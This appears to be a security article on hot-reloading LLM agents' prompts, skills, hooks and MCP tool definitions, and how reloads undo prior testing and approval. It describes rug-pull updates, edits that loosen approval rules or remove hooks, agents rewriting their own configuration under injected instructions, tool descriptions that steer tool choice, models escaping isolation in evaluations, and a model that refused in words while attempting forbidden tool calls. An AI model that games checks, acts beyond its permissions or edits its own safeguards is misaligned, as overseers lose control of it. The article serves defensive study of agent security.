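# Hot-Reloading LLM Agents and Plugins: The Security Risks of Changing Runtime Logic After Deployment

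## What are hot reloading and immutability?

Hot reloading means replacing part of a program while it keeps running. Under immutability, by contrast, nobody edits a deployed version in place, and every change, however small, becomes a new version. Both ideas are older than today's AI systems, but they now matter for the security of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. Much of such an agent's behaviour depends on text files and settings that people can replace without changing the model. An organisation can therefore approve one agent and be running a different one under the same name a week later.

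### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It has no memory between calls. Its output can name a tool, but other software has to run that tool. This software sends the model a prompt, executes the action that the model's output specifies, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats until the task ends. A glossary from the AI company Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), gives the usual formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", in which the harness is everything except the model.

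*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness by function into eight components, including memory, tool interfaces, permissions and sandboxing (the technical limits on which files and networks the agent can reach). For security, a list of the things somebody can edit is more useful. Together, these things make up the agent's runtime logic, which is everything that decides how a deployed agent behaves. The list below is close to one in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), which also counts the choice of model as part of the configuration.

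| Part of the runtime logic | What it is | An edit that changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that runs the loop and executes actions | Raising the number of retries after a failure |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request | Deleting the sentence that tells the agent to flag conflicting evidence |
| Skills | Folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for them | Naming a different command in a procedure |
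| Tool definitions | The name, description and input format of each tool, which the model reads to decide how to use it | Rewording a description so that the model picks the tool more often |
| Hooks | Commands that the agent software runs automatically at a set point, such as before a tool call | Removing a check that ran before every file change |
| Permissions | Rules on which actions run automatically, need approval or are forbidden | Letting the agent submit web forms without asking |
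| Choice of model | The model and version that the harness calls, with its settings | Switching to a newer release |

Some of these parts come from outside. Many agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A plugin is an installable package that can add skills, hooks, tools or code, so it may change parts listed in several rows of the table at once.

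The material around the model has large effects on both performance and safety. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of programming agents. The test had only 50 tasks and did not equalise computing effort, so the exact ratio is unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and the company then built a new evaluation of how readily its models attack systems outside their assignment. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could be more than a hundred times lower with the production harness and system prompt than in the research set-up. This figure comes from OpenAI and applies only to that evaluation, but it is evidence against treating safety as a property of the model alone. United Nations University likewise argues that evaluators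 should assess the model together with its tools, memory and permissions.

### Text that works like code

Editing an agent's written instructions can change its behaviour, whereas editing ordinary software's documentation does not change how the program runs. *Skillware* (2026) calls these instructions "natural-language behavioral source", meaning lasting text that, like source code, has an address, a way of being activated and a change history, but lacks the determinism of a formal programming language.

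Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested whether adding one sentence of instruction would change which conventions coding agents follow. They built 40 small Python projects in which the project's instruction file prescribed one convention while the existing code followed another. For example, a file might prescribe printing status messages where every module used a logging library. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence over documentation and asked for a list of the inconsistencies, 91.4% of choices followed the code. Only that sentence differed between the two conditions.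 Each agent kept its own model and worked on the same 40 projects in both, for 320 runs in all.

They explain that the agent software gives the model the instruction file as an instruction but the code only as output from a file-reading tool, and developers train models to give tool output lower priority. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. The study used only harmless conventions, so it does not measure how agents respond to a malicious line. But it suggests that anyone who can edit the instruction file has more influence over the agent than the thousands of lines of code the file describes.

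People often edit such text. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and found that 55% of revisions changed a rule or procedure. They then gave language models the old and new versions, with requests to which the changed rule applied. Across 16 open-weight models, adding a rule raised compliance with it by an average of 41 percentage points. In one case, the maintainer of a note-taking skill had added a line requiring the agent to read a project index first. None of 80 sampled answers complied under the old version, and 43 of 80 did under the new one.

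Text influences a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee it, as the result of 43 out of 80 also shows. The effect shrank further when agents could decide whether to open the skill, with four agents keeping about half of the gain in required actions. Gertler and colleagues distinguish written guidance, which is context for the model, from checks that must always happen, which need a hook or some other control outside the model's discretion. But hooks and permissions are also files and settings, so someone who can edit them can remove the check.

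### Hot reload and its history

Hot reloading an agent replaces part of its runtime logic while it keeps running. Several current products can reload skills, tools or settings this way. The technique goes back to telephone exchanges.

Engineers at Ericsson began developing the programming language Erlang in 1986 to control exchanges that handled many thousands of calls at once. Armstrong (2007) recalls in *A History of Erlang* that engineers had to be able to change code on the company's earlier AXE exchange without stopping the system. Armstrong's later article *Erlang* reports that the specification for such exchanges allowed at most four minutes of downtime a year.

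According to the official manual page *Compilation and Code Loading*, an Erlang system can hold two versions of a module, "current" and "old". When an engineer loads a new version, it becomes current and the previous one becomes old. Processes already running the old code continue with it, so one running system may contain two sets of behaviour for a while. A process switches to the new code only when it makes a call that names both the module and the function, because such calls always go to the current version. If the engineer loads a third version, the system deletes the old code and terminates any process still using it.

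Armstrong's article gives an even smaller example, a server process that loops, holding some stored data and a function for processing requests. When a programmer sends it a message containing a new function, the server continues with that function and its existing data. An agent that receives a new system prompt halfway through a conversation changes in much the same way, keeping its history but getting new rules for acting on it.

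Researchers applied the idea to other languages under the name dynamic software updating. Hicks, Moore and Nettles (2001), in *Dynamic Software Updating*, presented a system for C-like languages that could update code, data and data types at points the programmer chose, while checking that the types still matched. PLUM, a programming-languages group at the University of Maryland, later built general-purpose systems for C and Java. According to a survey by Islam, Prokhorenko and Babar (2022), *Runtime Software Patching*, many of these methods use a patch that contains new code, a list of safe points for applying it, and routines that convert the program's existing data to suit the new version. The updating system waits for the program to reach a safe point, loads the code, converts the data and lets execution continue.

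Replacing a paragraph in a skill needs none of that machinery, which is much of its appeal. But no compiler or type checker can verify that a new instruction fits the conversation already under way, or that it is sensible at all.

There are good reasons to want hot reloading. Islam and colleagues point out that stopping a program cuts off user sessions and network connections and can lose its working data. Administrators may put off security patches to avoid the interruption, so a system that can't be updated while it runs may stay vulnerable for longer. For an agent, the working data includes the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and notes on an unfinished task. Unless the harness has saved these, the agent has to start over after a restart. Developers also want to change a sentence and see the effect on the next request. According to *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (2025),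 some development environments already include dynamic updating, and programmers can use it to try out prototype features in running software.

### Immutability and its history

The case for immutability grew out of problems with long-lived servers. Administrators used automated tools to repeatedly apply the latest configuration to the same machines. *Immutable Server* (2013), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, explains that the tools could not manage every setting, so the machines slowly diverged. A companion entry, *Phoenix Server*, defines this configuration drift as unrecorded ad hoc changes and recommends regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from scratch. An immutable server is also never changed between rebuilds. Engineers alter a base image, test it, start new servers from it and discard the old ones.

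Containers made the practice routine. A container image packages an application with the libraries and default settings it needs, and Docker's *What is an image?* states as a principle that nobody can modify an image after creating it. The *Containers* page in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, says to make changes by building a new image and recreating the container from it. Such an image is an artefact, a bundle that people review, store and deploy as one unit. An agent built on the same principle would carry its prompts, skills, tool definitions and hooks inside the artefact, so correcting one sentence would require a new release. Drift, for an agent, is any difference between the approved runtime logic and the logic now running.

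In return for the inconvenience, operators know the state of a new instance, because it comes from a known image. Their tests remain relevant because they deploy the same artefact they tested. Rollback also becomes easy. HashiCorp's *Well-Architected Framework* describes a set-up in which the management software replaces failing containers with the previous working version. Undoing a live patch is harder because, according to Islam and colleagues, it amounts to a second live patch in the opposite direction, with the same demands for consistency. Tampering is also easier to spot. Any altered file is a reason to investigate when nobody may edit files in place, whereas it could be routine maintenance if staff edited them every day.

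*Immutable Server* makes an exception for some configuration, which stays outside the image for the server to read when it starts or fetch from a central registry. It advises keeping such settings few and testing them. A web server's settings might be an address and a few limits, but an agent's often include its prompts, tool lists and permission rules. The agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even if nobody has altered its container.

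### Digests, pins, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. People can use it to tell whether an artefact has changed because, as Docker's *Image digests* explains, even a small change to the contents produces a completely different digest. Under the OCI (Open Container Initiative) container image specification, anyone who received the expected digest securely can check content from an untrusted source by recomputing its digest.

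A pin is an instruction to use one exact version, usually named by its digest. Without one, an operator who requests an image by a tag such as "latest" may receive different contents next month, because publishers can reuse tags.

A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key vouched for one exact artefact. In *Agent Skills* (2026), Florencio Cano Gabarda of Red Hat recommends requiring signatures on skills and checking them before use. He notes that no widely known initiative to sign skills existed in March 2026.

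An attestation is signed evidence of which software a machine is running or how an artefact was built. Gertler and colleagues propose creating an attestation when an agent starts, to identify its initial configuration and the software that will record later changes.

### Who can cause a change

Changes can reach an agent between releases, between runs or during a run. Four parties can cause them, and the altered file may look the same whoever was responsible.

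The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, makes most of the ordinary changes to a deployed agent, such as fixing a prompt, adding a tool or moving to a new model. Its employees have the same access, so a malicious insider can make an edit that looks like maintenance.

An outside publisher that supplies a skill, plugin or tool can update it later. Cano Gabarda warns that if the operator's software installs upgrades automatically, an upgrade can add malicious code or a new vulnerability to a skill that was safe at first. A rug pull is an update that makes a skill, plugin or tool malicious after someone has approved it.

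An intruder who gains access to the files can rewrite instructions or add scripts that run with the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the user's. Cano Gabarda does not rate this risk very high because the intruder must already have access to the file system, but still advises operators to restrict and log write access.

An LLM agent can change its own running logic, which has no close counterpart in the history of servers. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes prompts, tools, skills and code as "editable agent state", and Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now generate portions of their own harness code and configuration. In the study by Wang and colleagues, more than a third of the recorded skill revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot. Those revisions changed files stored in code repositories, which people can inspect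 before use. An agent with write access to its own live configuration may skip that inspection, and it may be acting on instructions that an attacker hid in a web page or document it was reading.

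## How do today's agents reload their logic?

In most products, an ordinary action such as saving a file starts a reload. Seconds later, the running agent may have a new tool, a looser permission or a reworded procedure, even though nobody has released a new version. Products differ in how they handle these changes and whether they give anyone a chance to object.

### The reload cycle

A full reload has four steps:

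1. The agent software finds out that something has changed. Often a watcher, a routine that monitors files, notices an edit. Sometimes an outside server sends a notification.
2. The software reads the new version and checks that it is usable.
3. It replaces the live copy in memory with the new version.
4. Work already in progress either finishes under the old version or moves to the new one.

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, follows this cycle closely. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, its central process, the Gateway, watches a settings file. Many text editors save by writing a temporary file and renaming it, so the Gateway waits for this activity to stop before reading the file. It then checks the file against a schema, which defines the allowed settings and their possible values. If the check fails,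 the Gateway keeps its existing configuration. The rejected edit stays on the disk, however, so someone who opens the file to see how the agent is set up may be reading settings that never took effect.

The Gateway prepares a complete replacement set of hooks before switching to it, and keeps the old set if the new one fails to load. Events already running finish with the hooks they started with, so for a short time the agent uses both sets, much as an Erlang system can run current and old code side by side.

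Other settings have their own rules for when a change takes effect. A new expiry time for approvals affects only approvals that the Gateway issues afterwards, and a terminal that is already open keeps its shell. But if the owner revokes a command on a connected device, the Gateway cancels any run of that command already under way. Anyone reconstructing an incident would need to know when each setting took effect for each piece of work, which they can't determine from the file's time stamp alone.

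### What OpenClaw changes without a restart

OpenClaw has two reload modes. In "hybrid" mode, the default, the Gateway applies the changes it can while running and restarts itself to apply the rest. In "off" mode, it still watches and validates the file, but changes take effect only after someone restarts the Gateway by hand.

Hybrid mode applies changes to most of the runtime logic without a restart. The settings it reloads this way include the agent's settings and choice of model, its tools and skills, MCP connections, hooks and scheduled jobs, and the lists of allowed and forbidden plugins. They also include approval settings for commands and plugins, the install policy, and the list of security-audit findings to suppress. Changes to the network port and address, the authentication mode, user roles and encryption need a restart.

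This division appears to depend on how hard a setting is to change in a running process, not on how much harm the change could do. A server can't easily switch ports while clients are connected, but it can apply a looser approval rule to the next command. Some of the most sensitive settings are therefore among the easiest to reload.

If a setting matches no rule, OpenClaw restarts the Gateway as a precaution. In hybrid mode, the Gateway restarts itself, which interrupts service without giving anyone a chance to refuse the change. For example, although owners can enable or reconfigure a plugin live, installing or updating one requires a restart because the Gateway relies on package information it collected at startup and does not look for new files. Hybrid mode schedules this restart automatically, while off mode leaves it to the owner.

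OpenClaw treats direct edits to the file as "untrusted until they validate", but validation is only a schema check of the file's form. It catches a word where a number belongs, but it can't establish who edited the file or why, so a correctly formatted change that weakens the approval rules still passes. OpenClaw sets a firmer limit for devices paired with the Gateway, where a reload never grants a command that nobody has approved.

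Off mode disables live reloading, but the setting that selects it is in the same file. Anyone who can edit that file, which may include the agent itself, can switch back to hybrid mode, and the change takes effect no later than the next restart.

### Claude Code's skills

Claude Code watches the folders that hold a user's personal skills and a project's shared ones. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, if anyone adds, edits or deletes a skill there, the change takes effect within the current session. If a top-level skills folder did not exist when the session began, the user has to restart Claude Code before it can watch that folder. The set of skills can also grow without an edit, because Claude Code looks for skills in a subfolder when the agent starts working on files there.

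A skill already in use behaves differently, because Claude Code does not reread its file on later turns. In a normal session, the model at first has only a short description of each skill. When the user or the model invokes a skill, Claude Code inserts its full text into the conversation as a single message, which stays there for the rest of the session. When Claude Code summarises a long conversation to free up space, it reattaches the text from each skill's latest invocation, up to the first 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill and 25,000 across all skills.

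An agent halfway through a task therefore keeps the instructions it started with. This protects the task from a malicious edit, but it also means the agent keeps following a bad instruction after somebody has corrected the file. If the user invokes the skill again, the new text is presumably added to the conversation alongside the old, and the model may follow either.

The header of a skill file can select a model, add hooks that run while the skill is active, and list tools that the agent may use without asking. Anthropic tells users to review a project's skills before trusting it, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access". In a project folder, those tool permissions take effect only after the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. That consent applies to the folder rather than to a particular version of the skill.

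A skill's text can also include shell commands. When somebody invokes the skill, Claude Code runs the commands and replaces them with their output before the model receives anything, so the model does not decide whether they run. Administrators can disable these commands for most skills, and users cannot override that choice if it is made in centrally managed settings. Unless the commands are disabled, anyone who can edit a skill can change which commands run on the machine as well as what the model reads.

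The session loads the other parts of a plugin only after the user runs a reload command.

### Claude Code's hooks in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic used to be stricter about changes to hooks. Because hooks run automatically and can read, change or delete any file that the user can, a malicious one can do damage without the model deciding anything. In October 2025, Anthropic told users that direct edits to hooks did not take effect immediately. Claude Code copied the hooks at startup and used that copy throughout the session. If something outside Claude Code changed them, it displayed a warning, and the new version applied only after review in a menu. Anthropic said this "prevents malicious hook modifications from affecting your current session." It gave no protection beyond that session, since the next launch would copy the hooks again.

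At some point in the thirteen months to November 2026, the default reversed. Anthropic's guide now says that when someone edits the settings files during a session, "the file watcher normally picks up hook changes automatically", and it describes the menu as a place to browse hooks. Convenience is a plausible motive, because a developer writing a hook wants to try it without restarting, but that is a guess.

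Users can now check such changes by attaching a hook to an event called ConfigChange, which occurs when an outside program or editor changes a settings or skills file during a session. The hook can log the change or block it, though Anthropic's example only logs it. A company could use the event to recover some of the 2025 protection and extend it to skills, which the old snapshot of hooks did not cover.

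This protection works only if somebody configures it well. For most events, Claude Code lets an action proceed if a hook fails with an unexpected error code, unless the user has specified that failures should block it. When a ConfigChange hook blocks an edit by returning the standard blocking code, the user sees no message and may never learn of the attempt unless the hook also records it. A project's settings file can also disable hooks, overriding the user's own preference. An organisation's managed settings are a safer place for a ConfigChange hook because hooks there still run when a project disables the others.

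### Tool definitions over MCP

OpenClaw and Claude Code mostly reload files on a machine the operator controls, whereas tool definitions often come from someone else's server. Under MCP, the agent software, acting as a client, asks the server for its list of tools and passes the definitions to the model. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the standard's rules about change affect many agents.

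In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the server notifies the client that its tool list has changed, the client requests the list again, and the server returns the updated definitions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In an example for the official Python SDK, when the model calls a tool named `enable_reports`, the server adds a second tool while running, and subscribed clients then fetch the list again and find the new tool (Model Context Protocol). Most developers using the TypeScript SDK never write the notification themselves, because the SDK sends it when they enable or remove a tool (Model Context Protocol, *Notifications*).

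Since the revision of 28 July 2026, clients have had to opt in to notifications of changes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client opens a stream and names the types of notification it wants, and the server must not send any others. A client that doesn't ask for tool changes receives no notice of them.

Servers must also attach a lifetime to every tool list, a requirement that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists among the revision's minor changes. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, the server sets a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so the client reuses its copy for five minutes and fetches a new one when it next needs the list after that. A notification makes the copy stale immediately. The lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before the lifetime ends. Because the server sets the lifetime, it also influences how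 often clients check for its changes. Not subscribing to notifications delays a changed definition, but the client will normally still pick it up after its copy expires.

Clients of one server can also end up with different lists. Servers may divide long tool lists into pages with separate lifetimes, and the Model Context Protocol does not guarantee that the pages match, so a client can combine old and new definitions. The server may also return different tools depending on the credentials in the request. The protocol gives a legitimate reason for this: callers should be offered only the tools they have permission to use. But it means that a security reviewer and an ordinary employee may get different lists from the same address.

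The protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool definition is still the one that was approved. In the current draft specification, a definition has no field for a version, digest or signature. To detect a change, a client has to keep the old definition, or its own digest of it, and compare it with the new one. A proposal called SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a digest for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that had already built similar checks, listed the proposal as open on 1 May 2026. In late November, the proposal was not on Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals.

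Skills delivered over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are further ahead. An optional extension that lets servers supply them became final in September 2026, according to the MCP working group responsible for it. Arcade, which runs MCP gateways for businesses, described the draft shortly before then in *skills over mcp explained*. The server lists each file in a skill with its size and digest, which a client can use to detect a damaged or altered copy. But the digest comes from the same server as the file, so if the server's owner changes the skill, the digest changes too, and only a client that has kept the earlier digest can detect the change.

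Arcade describes live updating as one of the extension's advantages, since every connected agent gets the new version without reinstalling anything. But when OpenAI added support in August 2026, it stored a copy of each skill when the publisher submitted a plugin, so later changes on the server did not reach OpenAI's users.

Change notifications don't reliably reveal changes to a tool. Under the specification, servers that support them "should" send one when the tool list changes, but they aren't required to. The code behind a tool can also change while its definition stays the same, in which case no notification is called for. A publisher planning a rug pull could exploit either gap.

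Clients have also varied in how they respond to notifications that a server's tool list has changed. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user described a test server that started with one tool and then added another. Cursor's command-line agent ignored the notification, and the second tool stayed unavailable until a restart. The user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code. An earlier report, *MCP client update tools*, described a workaround in which updating the time stamp on Cursor's MCP configuration file made Cursor fetch the list. In a GitHub discussion, *Using notifications/tools/list_changed*, one participant told a developer that Claude Desktop did not support the notifications. These are individual accounts of particular releases, and newer versions may behave differently.

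One reply in the first Cursor thread called the behaviour a client bug, though its writer could not find a sentence in the specification requiring clients to fetch the list again. The July 2026 revision recommends but does not require that clients replace a stale list when they next need it. According to Model Context Protocol, the official Python client discards its stored list as soon as a notification arrives. Anthropic began rolling out support for the revision across its Claude products on the day of its release, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

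A client that ignores notifications may accidentally keep the same tool list for a whole session. Users in the Cursor thread considered this a defect because it stops a server from offering some tools only after a login or only when a task needs them. The fixed list is also a weak safeguard, since the tool specification does not require the client to compare the new list with the old one after a restart.

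### Who has to agree to a change

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications make clear which tools the model has. It does not call for new approval when a tool's definition changes. In Claude Code, too, the user's consent may cover a folder whose contents can change later. The table compares how the products handle approval after a change.

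| Product | What reloads | What triggers it | Does a person have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, skills | Skill files, except text already in the conversation | A watcher detects an edit | No, but a ConfigChange hook can block the edit |
| Claude Code, other plugin parts | Plugin components other than skills | A reload command | The user gives the command |
| Claude Code, hooks in October 2025 | Hooks | Review in a menu after an edit | Yes |
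| Claude Code, hooks in November 2026 | Hooks | A watcher normally detects an edit | No, but a ConfigChange hook can block the edit |
| OpenClaw, hybrid mode | Most settings, including tools, approval rules and install policy | A watcher detects an edit, and the Gateway restarts itself if necessary | No |
| OpenClaw, off mode | Nothing until the next restart | A manual restart | Someone has to restart it, but need not review the changes |
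| MCP clients | Tool definitions | A notification, an expired copy or a restart, depending on the client | The protocol does not require it |
| OpenAI plugins with skills from MCP, August 2026 | Nothing live, because OpenAI stores a copy | A submission by the publisher | The publisher starts the import |

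## Why does a reload undo testing and approval?

After a reload, an organisation may be relying on evidence about an agent that it no longer runs, even if the new version is an improvement. The argument has three steps:

1. A test or approval concerns one version of the runtime logic at one time.
2. After a reload, a different version runs.
3. The earlier result carries over only if somebody has good reason to think that the change doesn't matter for whatever the test measured or the reviewer approved.

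The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how well people can predict the effects of a change. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions use an edited line and rule out effects on the rest. An agent's model receives all the active instructions together, and nobody can similarly trace which answers or actions a given sentence will affect.

### Time of check to time of use

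Security engineers have long known of a flaw with the same structure, called time-of-check to time-of-use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the check.

In the classic example, a program with administrator privileges writes files on behalf of ordinary users. It first checks with the operating system whether the user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to one the user may not write to, and the program opens that file with its own privileges. The attack works because both steps use the file's name, which can be made to point to another file, rather than a handle, which refers to one particular open file.

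Approvals of agents often cover a named folder or server address rather than particular contents, so the contents can change while the approval stays in place. An approval tied to a digest of the contents would apply only to the version that was reviewed. The gap between check and use is also much longer for agents than in a file-swapping attack, where the attacker may have only milliseconds. A publisher who wants to exploit an old approval can wait for months. Often a colleague's routine edit, rather than an attack, makes the running version differ from the approved one.

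MITRE advises locking a resource before the check so that it stays the same until use. Shortening the time between check and use makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the flaw. By analogy, testing an agent more often reduces the time it runs untested logic, while keeping the same version from test to use prevents untested changes to the parts held fixed.

Most research on this flaw in agents concerns the data they read. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel and office software. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it hadn't changed. Three defences combined reduced the share of completed runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only two papers in this category, *Mind the Gap* and one about browser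 agents. The argument that the same flaw applies to an agent's own instructions therefore relies on the similarity between the two cases, with little direct research behind it.

### How far small edits change behaviour

If small edits had small and predictable effects, the third step would be easy to satisfy. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models imitation tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for things the rules forbade. Most requests used tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each request ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, the same prompt with three added sentences about checking authorisation and privacy, and the neutral prompt with three added sentences encouraging the agent to use its tools. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent attempted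 no forbidden tool call. Each figure is based on roughly 750 runs.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Three safety sentences added | Three tool-use sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Someone might add the tool-use sentences simply to get more complete answers. As an engineer might expect, the sentences made five of the six models less safe, and they halved GPT-5.2's share of safe runs. But DeepSeek's share more than doubled, mainly because the model unexpectedly made fewer tool calls of any kind, which Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain.

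A test that checked only the agent's replies could also have missed the problem. With the tool-use sentences in place, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, but in 211 of those cases it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. The requests were mostly adversarial and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary use today.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, included newer models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked whether a system prompt makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or just readier to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a proportion into a score on the normal curve, the two measures are:

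- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- refusal threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse

Across 13 models, the type of system prompt affected the refusal threshold (c) much more than discrimination (d′). Average c was 0.553 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 under prompts that emphasised refusing, and it fell in every model. With d′ held at about 2.36, a typical value in the study, these thresholds imply that refusals of unsafe requests rise from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. An operator who adds a warning to the prompt and then tests only harmful requests won't see the increase in refusals of safe ones. However, the three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and the study didn't test agents carrying out tasks.

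Reviewers also can't judge how much an edit matters from its subject. In the 17 models examined in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), instructions about persona or format changed the models' internal processing more than safety instructions did, and deeper changes were associated with larger effects on behaviour. A change of tone that a reviewer approves without scrutiny may therefore matter more than a change to a safety instruction. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes models as extremely sensitive to minor changes in phrasing, even when the meaning stays the same, so rewording can matter too.

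Tool descriptions similarly affect which tool an agent picks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions and the last digit of their names. One description had an extra sentence calling the tool the most effective for the purpose and telling the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio from more than seven to one to above eleven to one. The researchers tested each pair in both orders because GPT-4.1 strongly favoured whichever of two identical tools came first.

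GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly almost as often with the edit (78.9% of cases) as in a comparison with identical descriptions (81.0%). A test of whether the agent completes its task could therefore pass both before and after an edit that sends most requests, and the data in them, to a different supplier. Adding that a tool "is maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it almost five times as often as the version with the original description, but made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B. Switching the model can therefore change the effect of a description even if the description stays the same.

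While that experiment used promotional edits, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) imitated ordinary maintenance. A language model revised 123 MCP servers over several rounds, with instructions to keep existing functions working, and agents attempted 201 tasks on the original and revised versions. After five rounds, scores from an LLM judge fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only by about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison somewhat favours the original versions, because the researchers had checked that agents could do the tasks with the original tools.

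In one case, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city and found all the trains. The revised description of the ticket tool mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. This was true and looked helpful, but the agent now looked up the codes first and searched between just two stations. Its score fell from 10 out of 10 to 5.

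Some changes were much safer than others. On the ten-point scale, adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 on average, editing a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. An operator could use findings like these to justify lighter testing for some kinds of edit, but they are averages, and removing a tool the agent needs can still matter a great deal.

### How quickly the tested combination disappears

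Even when each part of an agent rarely changes, the whole combination can change often. For example, if an agent has 20 components, each with an independent 5% chance of changing in any week, the probability that all 20 are unchanged is about 36% after one week (0.95²⁰) and about 1.7% after four weeks (0.95⁸⁰).

The 5% is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change altered a description or destination while all the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was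 zero days. That figure appears to count from first publication, when publishers are probably busiest fixing mistakes, so it is less informative about a server that has been running for a year.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. By the end, seven gave different responses under the same version number. If tools change at a steady rate, that is about 1.1% of them a week. The next table shows how the illustrative result depends on the assumptions.

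| Assumption about the 20 components | Tested combination intact after one week | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Each changes independently, 5% a week | 36% | 1.7% |
| All change together, 5% a week, as parts of one plugin might | 95% | 81% |
| Each changes independently, at the rate in the *ProbeID* test | About 80% | About 40% |
| Each changes independently, 5% a week, but only one change in ten matters and the rest are ignored | 90% | 67% |

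The last row matters most for the third step of the argument. If operators could reliably recognise the nine in ten changes that are harmless, an approval would last much longer. The experiments on prompts and tool descriptions give reason to doubt that operators can do this by reading the edits.

### When old and new logic run together

A reload in the middle of a task can create a mixed state, a combination of old and new parts that nobody chose. Suppose a customer-service agent promises a refund, and the operator then reloads its instructions with a rule against refunds. The conversation now contains both the promise and the rule. The operator may have tested both sets of instructions from the start of a conversation, but never a switch partway through. With five parts that can each be old or new, there are 32 possible combinations.

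The agent's list of tools can also get out of step with the server. The tianpan.co blog post *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session* explains that an MCP tool call names a tool but doesn't identify which version of the list the client was using. The model may choose a tool from an old description, and the server then runs whatever that name refers to now. The model may also guess a common name that was never on its list, such as `create_issue`, and the call will work if the server has just added a tool with that name. The post documents no such incident, but the mechanism is plausible.

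Large organisations can add another delay by putting a searchable index between agents and tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) presents a system that updates its index every 15 minutes. Until the next scheduled update or a manual refresh, agents may choose tools using outdated information.

### When nobody recorded which version acted

After an incident, investigators need to know what instructions, tools and permissions the agent had when it acted. If the operator kept only the current files, that information may be gone. The investigators then can't tell whether a malicious edit, a careless edit or an ordinary model mistake caused the incident, and the person who approved the agent can't show that a different version did the damage.

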